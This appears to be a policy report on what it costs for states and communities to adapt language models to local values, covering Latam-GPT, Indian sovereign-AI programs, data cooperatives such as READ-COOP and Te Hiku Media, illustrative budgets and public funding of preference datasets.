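Latam-GPT is a model for Latin America and the Caribbean, coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). Euronews (2026) reports $550,000 in funding, mainly from CAF, the region's development bank, but Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* reports $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF. The total probably leaves out a lot of donated labor. Marca Chile (2026) reports that the project has 60 AI specialists. If each gave three months of work at $30,000 a year, their time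 alone would be worth $450,000.

The project saved money by training a foreign model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on more text instead of building one from scratch. In the slides *Latam GPT* (NTT DATA, 2026), Omar Florez, the project's head of pre-training, compares the costs of the two approaches for a model with 70 billion weights. Training from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would cost $1.2 million, while continued pre-training of an existing model on 300 billion tokens would cost $360,000.

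The slides probably understate the saving. Training on 2 trillion tokens takes 6.7 times as much computing as training on 300 billion, so at the same hourly rate it would cost $2.4 million. The resulting model would also have less knowledge than Llama, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. But continued pre-training can cause a model to lose earlier knowledge. In one of the team's experiments, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 73% to 63%.

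Florez lists preference training with DPO as the final stage, but the published model hasn't been through it. The description of version 1.0 on Hugging Face covers only continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page listed only that model and a small text classifier. The model had 891 recent downloads, not counting people who used a hosted copy.

Supervised fine-tuning may still have changed the model's values, since Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage sets most of a model's stances. The project's benchmarks can't show whether it did, because they consist of questions with known answers. One has 200,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database, and the other has 2,000 from conversations with Latin American users.

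*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) reports a regional gap in knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 88% on questions in Spanish about Spain but 81.5% on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. Regional training isn't guaranteed to narrow the gap. PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models.

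Latam-GPT's latest support is also for computing. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft will provide $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, along with technical help. CENIA can't spend the credits on annotators.

### India's billion-dollar program

India has allocated 103 billion rupees over five years to its IndiaAI Mission, or about $1.1 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. Spending has been slower than planned. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion, then allocated 10 billion for 2026–27. More than 85% of the mission's computing subsidies have gone to developers of Indian generative models.

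BharatGen, a government-backed project that builds models for Indian languages, received the largest award in one round of funding. Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*, puts the award at 9.89 billion rupees ($110 million), 200 times Latam-GPT's budget. The Department of Science and Technology is providing another 2.35 billion rupees ($26 million). *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) presents the project's first model as a foundation that others can align later. Indian languages make up more than a quarter of its training text, so language was a priority from the start.

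Some Indian companies have worked on values, but have mostly relied on other AI models to make the judgements. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes adapting a model from the French developer Mistral. Sarvam used Llama 3.3 70B to check the example answers for political, national and cultural bias, and Llama flagged about 0.5% of them. One answer to a question about American election districts had turned into a statement about China's policy of non-interference, probably because the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had written it.

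Sarvam replaced the flagged answers using a version of DeepSeek R1 that the American company Perplexity had altered to remove such bias. It also rewrote about 5% of the answers to suit Indian life. Sarvam therefore relied on models from two American companies, one to flag biased answers and the other to help correct them. The published results cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, conversation and Indian languages, but they don't measure how much the model's values changed.

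Sarvam AI trained its later models from scratch on IndiaAI computing and wrote an internal specification for them, inspired by AI labs' constitutions. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the specification guided the safety examples. Sarvam then used Google's Gemini 3 to judge the models' answers in Indian languages on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length, but not on values.

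Gnani.AI, another recipient of computing subsidies, built actual preference data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes 98,744 pairs of answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Two models wrote the answers, and a third labeled almost all the pairs. The company used the data to train a judge model, but it hasn't checked the judge against the preferences of Indian people or released the model that learned from the judge.

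Recorded training for Gnani's released model took about 53,000 processor-hours, which would cost $213,000 at $4 an hour. These figures exclude failed runs and experiments. The IndiaAI Mission had approved 9.3 million hours of subsidized computing by August 2026, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is enough to repeat the recorded training about 175 times.

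The closest thing to a measured change in values at Gnani was unintended. On a test for stereotypes, the released model's bias score rose from 4.33 to 7.39 on questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, and fell slightly on questions that did. Raj and colleagues think the score rose because the model had become more likely to commit to an answer.

The same training also made the model worse at using Indian languages. It rewarded correct answers in mathematics and other tasks but not the choice of language. On one reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A government could pay for a model that answers in Tamil and lose much of the benefit at the next stage of training.

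### African languages and small models

Masakhane, a research network for African languages, has more than 1,000 participants from 30 countries, according to *Aligning AI with Culture* in Communications of the ACM. Local communities manage its research and can adapt open models such as Llama. The article doesn't mention any spending on preference data.

In *Reframing Impact* (2026), an AI Now Institute interview series, Chenai Chair uses Masakhane's experience to argue that companies promote new African datasets partly to reach new markets. Chair worries that this sidelines groups that have worked on African languages for years. In another AI Now Institute interview, Timnit Gebru proposes that small organizations combine their data and tools while each builds a model for its own purpose.

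Small models also appeal to developers who can't get advanced chips. Chandran's (2026) Rest of World report, *Nations Priced Out of Big AI Are Building With Frugal Models*, describes startups and researchers adapting open-weight models with less training text. The World Bank's *Small AI, big bets* describes a Nigerian startup's tool that runs offline on a small computer in the hospital ward and turns doctors' speech into clinical notes. The tool saves doctors time, but it doesn't need to express any particular values.

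Running a model on personal phones would be harder. ICTworks reports that only 24% of people in Africa owned a smartphone in 2024. About 60% of the region's mobile internet subscribers used phones too basic to run a useful model. A state could put computers in clinics and libraries instead, but they would cost more than shared hosting if many people used them. At the earlier estimate of $3,260 for a desktop that serves 1,000 people, the 500 desktops needed for half a million users would cost $1.63 million.

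The table compares the four options.

| Option | Example | Known cost | Work on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a national model | BharatGen | Awards of $110 million and $26 million | First model intended as a base for later alignment |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Gnani's Indian model | About $213,000 of recorded computing | AI-labeled pairs, used only in an unreleased version |
| Join a regional project | Latam-GPT | $550,000, plus $250,000 in cloud credits | Preference training planned, but no such model released by July 2026 |
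| Buy a localized service | OpenAI for Countries | Depends on the contract | Changes allowed by the lab |

Preference data for these languages exist outside the government programs. *Pragyaan* (2025) presents a dataset of 100,000 items in ten Indian languages. A model wrote the items and people refined them, with cultural grounding as one of the aims. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes about 28,000 Portuguese pairs that its developers produced with Alibaba's Qwen models. These pairs teach helpfulness, reasoning and when to refuse, so they are of little use to a government that wants different answers about religion or family. A state could still start from public data like these and spend its own money on the questions that divide its citizens.

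### An illustrative budget for 10 million people

This illustrative budget is for a state with five languages. The government wants separate data from three groups in each language, for example a religious majority, a religious minority and secular citizens, so it needs 15 sets of comparisons and 15 adapters. Each set contains 5,000 comparisons, the number Zhang and colleagues used to move a model towards traditional values, and three people judge each comparison. The budget assumes that one citizen in 20 uses the result and sends 500 messages a year.

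The state uses Inkling 2 Small on shared hosting. The budget uses twice the earlier cost per message and per training run because many models split words in less common languages into more tokens. In Raj and colleagues' tests, NVIDIA's original model used an average of 2.1 tokens per Hindi word and 5.0 per Malayalam word.

The local column uses assumed hourly rates of $3 for annotators and consultation participants, $10 for other staff and $30 for engineers. The US column uses the earlier rates of $15, $50 and $100.

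| Item | Repeated for each | Calculation | Local pay | US pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | State | 3 × 1,800 hours | $162,000 | $540,000 |
| Public consultation | Language | 1,000 people × 2 hours | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Instructions, translation and pilot | Language | 400 staff hours | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Comparisons | Group in each language | 5,000 choices × 3 annotators | $63,300 | $316,400 |
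| Tests of values | Group in each language | 200 prompts × 3 annotators | $2,500 | $12,700 |
| Safety tests | Group in each language | 20 staff hours | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Training | Group in each language | 5 runs × $324 | $24,300 | $24,300 |
| Messages | User | 500 × $0.0012 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$605,100** | **$1,458,400** |

With L languages and G groups in each, the total at local pay is roughly

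cost = $462,000 + L × ($10,000 + $6,200 × G)

The $462,000 covers the engineers and messages. A sixth language adds about $28,600, and a fourth group in all five languages adds $31,000. The total reaches $1.4 million with 20 languages and six groups in each. Costs rise quickly in a very diverse country, but the first few languages and groups add less than it costs to serve the public.

The budget assumes that the model already writes the five languages well. If it doesn't, computing would add an estimated $213,000 to $360,000, based on Gnani's and Latam-GPT's figures, and the state would have to host its own version of the model.

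The total of $605,100 is close to the $600,000 that the Inter-American Development Bank approved in June 2026 for a regional project to diagnose the state of AI in its member countries and advise them (IDB, 2026). IndiaAI's 2026–27 budget is about $770,000 for every 10 million Indians, so the illustration's total would take almost four fifths of a program budget of that relative size. The same money could employ 33 teachers or nurses for a year at $18,000 each. A finance minister might reasonably prefer to hire them, especially when citizens can use a foreign chatbot for free.

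### Do lower wages help?

Kenya, India and the Philippines already supply annotators to AI companies abroad, so some poorer states have trained workers and firms that know how to organize them. In the illustration, paying annotators $3 an hour instead of $15 cuts the cost of comparisons by 80%. The whole budget falls by only 59%, because computing costs the same everywhere. Computing's share of the budget rises from 22% to 54%.

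A government also has to compete with foreign employers. Doubling the pay of annotators and consultation participants to $6 would raise the total by $96,000. Competition for engineers matters more, since many can work remotely for foreign companies or emigrate. Paying them the US rate would add $378,000 and bring the total to about $983,000.

Experience with foreign labs is also of limited use. A worker who has spent two years following an American company's instructions may have learned to choose what that company wants, and trained workers in the capital may not speak the country's smaller languages. A government would need to write new instructions and recruit some new workers, and the budget includes only a modest amount for this.

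AI feedback could replace many of the annotators, but Ochieng and colleagues' results for the amaXhosa suggest that it may be least reliable in the languages where annotators are hardest to find. At local pay, replacing every human comparison would save at most $63,300, about a tenth of the budget, so a poor state has less reason than an American nonprofit to risk unreliable feedback.

### Computing, currency and foreign models

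Computing capacity is unevenly spread. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), a report on an index of AI in Latin America, says that Brazil has about 88% of the region's graphics processors and 92% of its computing capacity, but that Germany's capacity is 29 times as large as Brazil's. El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) puts Mexico's share of the region's processors at 2%. Latam-GPT's partners planned a supercomputer in northern Chile for nearly $5 million, about nine times the project's initial budget.

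Adapting a model needs far less than this, so a state can rent computing abroad, but it usually has to pay in dollars. Computing accounts for $324,300 of the illustrative budget. If the national currency lost 30% of its value against the dollar, that part would cost 43% more in local money and the whole project 23% more. Microsoft's credits protect Latam-GPT from this risk until they run out, when CENIA will have to find other funding. They also make it harder to move to another provider.

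Latin America's supply of engineers is improving. All 20 countries in the index offer master's degrees in AI, and 14 offer doctorates. But teams are hard to keep together because, as Tech Policy Press points out, changes of government often interrupt science policy in the region. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* argues that success depends on the political will to keep investing. An adapted model needs a new base model every year or so, and a single canceled budget could leave it out of date.

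Building on another developer's base model makes a state dependent on that developer. Latam-GPT came out in 2026 on a model that Meta had released in 2024, and anyone who uses Latam-GPT has to follow Meta's license. Running it also takes about 140 gigabytes of memory, which means renting at least two H100 processors for roughly $70,000 a year. Training a national model avoids the license, but Sarvam's experience shows that foreign values can still enter through the example answers.

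The larger problem may be that people don't use the result. TeleSemana cites Microsoft's estimate that 16.2% of working-age people in the Global South used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 28.8% in the Global North. Most people who do use AI can already choose a free chatbot from a lab. Tech Policy Press argues that these labs could adapt their products to Latin America at little extra cost. They could cheaply improve their chatbots' Spanish and local knowledge, but would have less reason to adopt a small country's position on abortion or religion if other customers might object.

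### Who speaks for the country?

Florez asks in the slides "Who decides what gets fine-tuned, what gets censored" in Latin America by 2030. If governments do nothing, foreign companies decide. Voters can at least remove an elected government over its choices. A national model can also be seen as extending powers that citizens already give the state, such as setting school curricula and deciding which languages public services use. Fabro Steibel, who runs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, told Communications of the ACM that developing countries also gain the ability to create technology instead of only consuming it.

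But a government can use the same powers to favor its own supporters. Most of the methods in Sarvam's bias check would work just as well for censorship. An official might want to find every answer that criticizes the government among 3.7 million examples, the number of prompts Sarvam selected. At Inkling 2 Small's prices, checking examples of 600 tokens each would cost about $700. Rewriting the 0.5% that the model flagged would add less than $20, so even a government that couldn't afford to consult its citizens could easily afford to remove criticism from the training data.

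Outsiders might not notice a change to one answer in 200, because it would barely affect ordinary benchmarks. Minorities also can't assume that a national model's safeguards will protect them. When Raj and colleagues tested Gnani's model on safety questions in 12 Indian languages, it scored 98% on harmless prompts but only 70% on gender and caste discrimination, its worst category.

India's programs show how narrow a range of people can be officially involved. BharatGen's eight advisers come from finance, technology, policy and defense, and include two former deputy chiefs of the armed forces, according to Kanchwala's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*. The advisers have no decision-making powers, so the board is weak evidence of military influence, but it also gives minorities no obvious way to influence the model. The government is also set to take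 a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidized computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. A stake that small brings little control, but a company that needs public computing has a reason to avoid offending the ministry that provides it.

Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country they surveyed, so a single national setting would serve many citizens badly even if the government meant well. Partly for this reason, the illustrative budget covers 15 adapters, with three groups in each language. Reducing this to one group per language would save only about $62,000, so cost is a weak reason to ignore minorities.

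Separate adapters could put users at risk because the host has to know which one each user wants. A government could use a list of people who chose a minority religion's version to persecute them. Chair discusses what organizers should do when communities refuse to take part in language projects, and a community with reason to fear the state may well refuse this one. It would be safer to let users choose any version without an account, and to let the group download its adapter and run it on a computer the government doesn't control.

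## Can communities pool their data and share the cost?

Groups with similar values can save a lot by pooling. In the example below, 20 groups that share an engineer, tools and a common dataset each pay about $13,000 instead of $67,000. But pooling is unlikely to give them much bargaining power with labs, and no cooperative has yet shown that it can cover its costs with preference data.

### How a data cooperative works

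A data cooperative belongs to the people whose data it holds. They agree to what it may do with their data and vote on its policies. The cooperative can license the data to outsiders, use it to build something for its members, or do both.

MIDATA, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2015, lets people pool their health data. Anyone with an account can become a member and vote at the general assembly. According to a New York Times article quoted by MIDATA, members decide case by case whether to share their data with researchers. Members also elect an ethics board that reviews the requests.

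MIDATA's members can withdraw their data at any time. This is harder to arrange for preference data, because deleting a comparison doesn't undo its effect on a model that a lab has already trained on it. A cooperative with its own adapter could at least train a new one without the withdrawn data, for about $108 at the prices given earlier.

Voting rules can stop large members from taking over. READ-COOP, an Austrian cooperative, runs Transkribus, an AI service that transcribes handwritten documents. According to *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, a case study written partly by READ-COOP's directors, individuals pay €250 for a share and €62.50 a year, and have one vote each. Institutions pay €1,000 for their first vote and can't hold more than five votes, however many shares they buy.

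The license sets out what outsiders may do with the data. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) describes a platform where dataset owners can share their data openly, limit it to research or education, restrict it to certain places, or charge for it. A group of churches could let other churches use its comparisons for free but charge companies. License and membership fees bring in income, but the cooperative has to pay for staff, servers, legal advice and audits.

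In a data trust, trustees manage the data and have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people it concerns, who may have no vote. A data union negotiates on its members' behalf, much as a labor union does, and doesn't have to hold their data. A volunteer project collects contributions for a shared purpose, usually without paying contributors or giving them ownership.

### Twenty groups and one engineer

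Suppose 20 congregations each want their own adapter. Each pays people to judge 1,000 pairs of answers on sensitive subjects such as grief, and an AI judge labels another 9,000. Together they buy 10,000 human comparisons on matters they agree about, such as how to reply clearly or help someone in danger. They also hire a coordinator for 1,000 hours a year at $50 an hour. An engineer does most of the work once for the whole group, then spends ten hours on each congregation's adapter.

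| First-year cost | One group alone | Each of 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, prompts and pilot | $4,000 | $200 |
| Engineer's setup and maintenance | $14,000 | $1,700 |
| Common dataset | $42,000 | $2,100 |
| The group's own comparisons | $4,490 | $4,490 |
| Training and tests | $2,380 | $2,380 |
| Coordinator | $0 | $2,500 |
| **Total** | **$66,870** | **$13,370** |

Most of the saving comes from the common dataset, which few congregations would buy on their own. Without that dataset, each congregation would pay $24,870 alone or $11,270 as part of the group, and would save only by sharing the instructions and the engineer. A congregation that relies on an AI judge can therefore get much of the benefit without sharing its members' judgements.

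Very small groups of congregations save nothing by pooling because they have to pay a coordinator. If they don't buy the common dataset, four congregations pay the same together as they would separately, so at least five are needed to save money.

### Who pays and who waits

Suppose the common dataset is worth $3,000 to each congregation. All 20 gain if they split the $42,000 cost equally, but each has a reason to wait for the others to buy it. Fourteen congregations could cover the cost at $3,000 each, so up to six can free-ride. If seven wait, the other 13 would have to pay $3,231 each, more than the dataset is worth to them, so nobody would get it.

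The congregations could sign pledges that take effect only once enough of them have signed. They could also share the dataset only with members, but this would exclude congregations too poor to join, even though giving them a copy would cost nothing.

READ-COOP limits some of its benefits in this way. Members get discounts on transcription, and the models that users publish on Transkribus work only there. In a 2023 survey, 30 of 34 members named the discounts as a benefit for institutions, although some complained about the closed models and data. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* defends the policy, arguing that large AI companies could use anything published openly to build competing tools.

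### When the groups disagree

Pooling judgements pulls a model towards the majority's view, as in the earlier grief example. If most of the other 19 groups prefer the secular reply, a devout congregation would get a model that suits it less, despite having 20 times as much data.

The groups can test how much they disagree before they pool any data. If one annotator from each group judges the same 200 pairs, the test costs about $280 per group at the low price. They should compare agreement between groups with agreement within each group. If members of one congregation agree with each other on 75% of the pairs about grief and with members of another congregation on 73%, the two congregations can probably share data on grief. They might still need separate data on marriage.

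Research cited in the READ-COOP case study found that cooperatives have generally succeeded when their members have similar interests. This suggests that a cooperative is more likely to work within a single faith or profession, though groups that disagree can still share an engineer.

Disagreement also complicates licensing. If every group has one vote, 11 of the 20 could license the common dataset to a lab that the other nine distrust. Letting each group decide about its own data, as MIDATA's members do, protects the nine. But it also lets the lab buy from whichever groups are willing to sell, which weakens the cooperative's bargaining position.

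### Bargaining with a lab

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* presents Siddarth's argument that cooperatives should negotiate over data on their members' behalf, because data often concern several people at once. She argues that a cooperative should owe its members the same kind of duty that a financial adviser owes clients. In *Data unions*, Curzon Price asks whether such bodies will shift power from large platforms to citizens in 2026.

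A cooperative's bargaining power depends on what the lab would do without a deal. The lab could hire people to make 10,000 comparisons for about $42,000, or have an AI judge make them for less than $200. It has no reason to pay the cooperative $100,000 unless the members' judgements are much better than both alternatives. Even if it paid $42,000, a community of 5,000 would receive $8.40 per member before expenses.

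Communities would also find it hard to refuse to sell effectively, because one member's data reveals the preferences of similar members. If 95% of the 5,000 members refused, the lab could still learn most of what it wanted from the other 250.

A cooperative has a stronger bargaining position if it represents most speakers of a small language, particularly one in which AI judges are unreliable. But the lab also has to want the data. Karya, an Indian nonprofit, pays low-income people to produce AI data. One of its co-founders says in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025) that its work on gender bias and tribal languages doesn't attract enough commercial interest, so donors pay for it. A community with unusual values may likewise have scarce data but no buyer.

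### Te Hiku Media

The best-known example of a community controlling its own AI data comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, New Zealand. It began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five tribes in the country's Far North. Its own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), describes thousands of hours of recordings, many of elders, that were slow to transcribe by hand. In 2018 Te Hiku Media won a government grant to teach computers the Māori language.

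With the community's consent, Te Hiku collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days, an average of about seven and a half minutes each, according to *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025). Te Hiku bought graphics processors at half price and trained a model on its own premises with open-source tools. The work led to the first synthetic Māori voice and a program that transcribes Māori.

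Te Hiku also wrote its own license, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It considers itself the guardian of the data, not the owner. It decides requests for access according to Māori custom, and any benefit from the data must go back to the people it came from. Te Hiku doesn't publish the data openly because most Māori and other indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology, while others could use it to colonize them "digitally".

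This was speech, not preference data. If 2,500 people spent a total of 310 hours comparing answers, at three minutes per comparison, they would produce 6,200 comparisons, or about 5,000 after the usual discards. Zhang and colleagues used about that many choices to move a model towards traditional values. But people can help preserve a language without agreeing about religion or politics, whereas they would have to take sides when comparing answers about values.

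Te Hiku also had decades of trust to draw on, and in 2019 it won a second government grant, from a data science fund. A new cooperative would have to build its own trust and find its own funding.

### Three cooperatives and their income

MIDATA, a health data cooperative, was still operating in 2026, but that doesn't show a cooperative can support itself by selling data. MIDATA compares sharing health data to donating blood and says its model works best without financial incentives.

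Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, tried to sell data from ride-hail and delivery drivers. Its free app recorded their hours, miles and pay, and showed them when and where they could earn more. The DRK Foundation describes a plan to sell the data to local and state governments, and Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports that the cooperative was selling combined data to municipalities by 2021. Drivers who joined could receive a share of any profits and serve on the board, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave the cooperative a grant.

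By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat as in a stage of "reflection and introspection", with funding and competition as its main challenges. It is unclear from the entry whether weak sales or high costs caused the trouble. But city governments have an obvious use for traffic and pay data, so a cooperative selling opinions about grief should expect at least as much difficulty.

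READ-COOP has the strongest record of the three, with 227 members and about 235,000 user accounts by October 2024. At the standard rates, its members' annual fees come to about €38,000, which is probably too little to employ one engineer, yet the cooperative had the equivalent of about 21 full-time staff. It earns most of its income by selling transcription to ordinary users and, through large contracts, to archives.

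It also started with technology that had received €10.6 million in public funding. Even so, it reduced its workforce slightly in early 2024, which cut staff costs from 85% to 70% of turnover. Attendance at its annual meeting fell from 62% of members in 2020 to 29% in 2025, while membership grew from 55 to 255. If it runs short of money, it can't easily sell itself to an investor. General-purpose language models are also getting better at reading handwriting, which threatens its main product.

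A year-long search for the case study found no cooperative besides READ-COOP that builds and hosts its own AI platform for others to use, so a preference-data cooperative would have few examples to follow. READ-COOP's experience suggests selling a service such as hosting or adapter training, because members' fees and data licenses are unlikely to cover a cooperative's costs.

### Selling data on a community's behalf

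Karya, Chopra's organization, gives workers ownership "in principle" of the datasets they produce, though it isn't a cooperative. If Google pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If Microsoft later buys the same dataset for $100, the workers receive the full $100. Such resales are possible only if buyers accept data that competitors can also buy, and Chopra says exclusive rights can cost ten times as much.

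Karya's pay starts at about 450 rupees ($5) an hour for simple tasks such as reading sentences aloud. If each judgement took three minutes at that rate, a usable comparison would cost about $0.42, including the usual discards and Karya's one-third markup. Karya would probably pay more for judging answers, because its rates rise with difficulty.

By July 2026, Karya had distributed $4.42 million in wages and registered more than 200,000 workers, an average of about $22 per registered worker. Some earn far more, but for most the income is a small supplement. The total covers wages, so it can't be used to work out how much workers have earned from resales.

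Karya's workers and subject experts also judge Claude's answers in seven Indian languages for Anthropic. This is close to preference work, and shows that a lab will pay for such judgements when it needs them. But Anthropic buys them for its own purposes, so the workers' communities have no say in what Claude learns from them. Project revenue covers Karya's project costs, while grants pay for expansion and for work the market won't fund. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* describes one such project, in which 20,000 low-income women helped identify gender bias in six Indian languages, with support from the Gates Foundation.

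Mozilla Data Collective is a British company with a social mission. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) reports that more than 190 organizations share over 600 datasets on its platform. The organizations set their own prices and keep the whole license fee, while buyers pay another 5% to the platform. As of June 2026, the payment system had not opened. The foundation has committed up to $10 million and already provided $5 million. The platform would need $100 million in license sales to earn $5 million from its 5% fee.

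More than half a million people have contributed for free to Common Voice, Mozilla's speech project. But SiliconANGLE reports that when generative AI arrived, some communities began to ask who profited from their recordings and wanted more control or payment.

### What volunteers can do

Volunteers have already built a large preference dataset that anyone can download. It comes from OpenAssistant, a project organized by the German nonprofit LAION. More than 13,500 people wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages, gave 461,292 quality ratings, and ranked alternative replies to the same prompt, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023). If each message took two minutes to write, paying the writers $15 an hour would have cost about $81,000.

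Relying on unpaid volunteers made the data less balanced. About 70% of the messages were in English or Spanish. Among the contributors who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. A congregation that relied on whichever members volunteered first might get a similarly narrow group.

Paid work can have the same problem. When Karya offered an early job to the first 100 people who answered a WhatsApp message, every one was a man, and most had the same surname. Karya now recruits through local nonprofits and uses access codes to make sure at least 60% of its workers are women.

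Aya, led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, reached more languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages, from about 3,000 people in 119 countries. These are examples for supervised fine-tuning, not comparisons. They average about 3,100 per language, far more than the 80 answers that shifted GPT-3's positions. However, Aya's volunteers weren't writing to express one community's values.

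OpenAssistant stopped collecting data in 2023, and its rankings cover answers that people and models wrote at the time. *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024) argues for continuous collection. It draws on projects such as Wikipedia and open-source software, and proposes that people who use a specialized model give feedback on it and get a better model in return. Their feedback would also go into a shared pool for other developers.

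A cooperative could collect comparisons from its own members as they use the model. If 1,000 members each send 500 messages a year and compare two replies for 1% of them, they produce 5,000 comparisons a year. The extra replies would cost only a few dollars, and the data would keep up with changes in the base model. But this works only if members keep using the model, and the groups in the Community Models trial mostly didn't.

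## What can public funding pay for?

Public money could pay for the parts of customization that many groups can share, such as prompts, comparisons and instructions, but most of it has gone to computing and base models. The US government and NVIDIA have committed $152 million to open models at a single institute. Meta paid the annotators of Community Alignment less than 1% of that amount, even by the higher of the earlier estimates.

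### A dataset that no single group would buy

Preference data are nonrival, so a published dataset's total value is the sum of its value to each user, while a private buyer counts only its own benefit. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 comparisons costs $422,000, the middle price in the earlier table, and is worth $5,000 to each of 100 large groups and $500 to each of 400 small ones. Its total value is $700,000, but no group would buy it alone.

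A company could collect the data and sell copies. At $5,000 a copy, it would cover its costs by selling to the large groups, but the small ones would go without. At $500 a copy, every group would buy, but the company would collect only $250,000, less than the $422,000 the data costs. If a government or foundation paid that cost and published the data, all 500 groups could use it.

The case is weaker if the data age quickly. If a dataset loses half its usefulness every year, its lifetime value is twice its first-year value (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so it has to produce $211,000 of benefit in the first year to be worth $422,000. If it loses 10% a year, $42,200 in the first year is enough.

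Prompts seem to stay useful longer than answers. Zhang and colleagues reused PRISM's prompts with newer answers, and so did the developers of Apertus, a public Swiss model. A funder worried about data going out of date could therefore spend more of its money on collecting prompts from many kinds of people.

Communities also disagree about which answers are better, so a funder could publish prompts, each with several varied answers, and leave the judging to them. A community would still have to pay people to judge the answers or find volunteers, but it would have much less to prepare.

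Officials might also buy data only in the majority's language or favor opinions that suit the government, and they have less reason than a congregation to notice that the data are useless. Publishing everything lets outsiders check for these problems. A funder could also match what communities raise themselves. This would show that members want the result, but it would favor richer communities.

### The open datasets that exist

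Companies have paid for much of the open preference data that people have produced.

| Dataset | Who paid | Coverage | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Research grants, including one from Meta | 1,500 people from 75 countries, mostly writing in English | 27,172 comparisons |
| HelpSteer3 | NVIDIA | English and 13 other languages | More than 40,000 comparisons |
| Community Alignment | Meta | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in five languages | 233,319 comparisons |
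| OpenAssistant | Volunteers gave their time | More than 13,500 people, in 35 languages | 461,292 quality ratings, plus rankings |

PRISM and Community Alignment are the most useful datasets for work on values. PRISM's participants held some conversations specifically about values or controversial subjects. HelpSteer3's annotators judged which answer was more helpful, on subjects including science and programming, so their judgments would do more to improve a model's general quality than to change how it answers questions about religion.

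HelpSteer3's license allows any use, including commercial use, with credit. PRISM's license allows the same for text that people wrote, but only non-commercial use of the models' answers. A congregation that charges for its model could reuse PRISM's prompts but would need new answers. Models also wrote the answers in Community Alignment, so a group should check those models' terms as well as the dataset's before selling anything trained on those answers.

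A public model can perform worse if its developers have to leave out data with restrictive licenses. When the Apertus team removed example answers with such licenses from a small model's training data, the model's average benchmark score fell from 0.443 to 0.417, with an especially large drop on a test of general knowledge. A public funder can avoid this problem by requiring a permissive license before it pays for any data.

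Meta and NVIDIA have provided a public benefit, but they chose the languages and the questions, and neither has to keep paying. Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has 60,000 speakers, and no company has much reason to collect their judgements. Public funders are better placed to pay for that work.

### How Apertus was given a Swiss charter

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and code. According to SATW's *Compliant by design*, training took several months on more than 4,000 NVIDIA chips, and the electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs.

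The project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), explains how the team tried to give the model Swiss values. They first wrote the Swiss AI Charter, which has 11 articles on subjects such as preventing harm, respectful communication and collective decision-making. They based it on constitutional traditions including neutrality, federalism and multilingualism.

They then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Average agreement was 97.3%, excluding people who were unsure. Agreement was this high partly because the principles are so general. Courtesy, for example, fits both a reply that suggests prayer and one that suggests a counselor. Residents ranked accurate knowledge and sound reasoning first, and collective decision-making, one of the most distinctively Swiss principles, near the bottom.

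To apply the charter, the team used Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, to pick out prompts that people answer differently depending on their ideology. Its labels matched those of volunteers 73% of the time. Together with additions from PRISM and another dataset, these made a set of 72,698 controversial prompts. Five Llama and Qwen models answered them, sometimes while playing a character based on the charter. Apertus also wrote ten answers to each prompt.

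Qwen3-32B then read the whole charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9. The training method converts a score into a rank among Apertus's own ten answers:

reward = number of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher ÷ 10

An answer that scores at least as high as eight of the ten gets a reward of 0.8, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. For the other 380,537 prompts, which mostly had uncontroversial answers, the team used one of the Skywork reward models instead of the charter.

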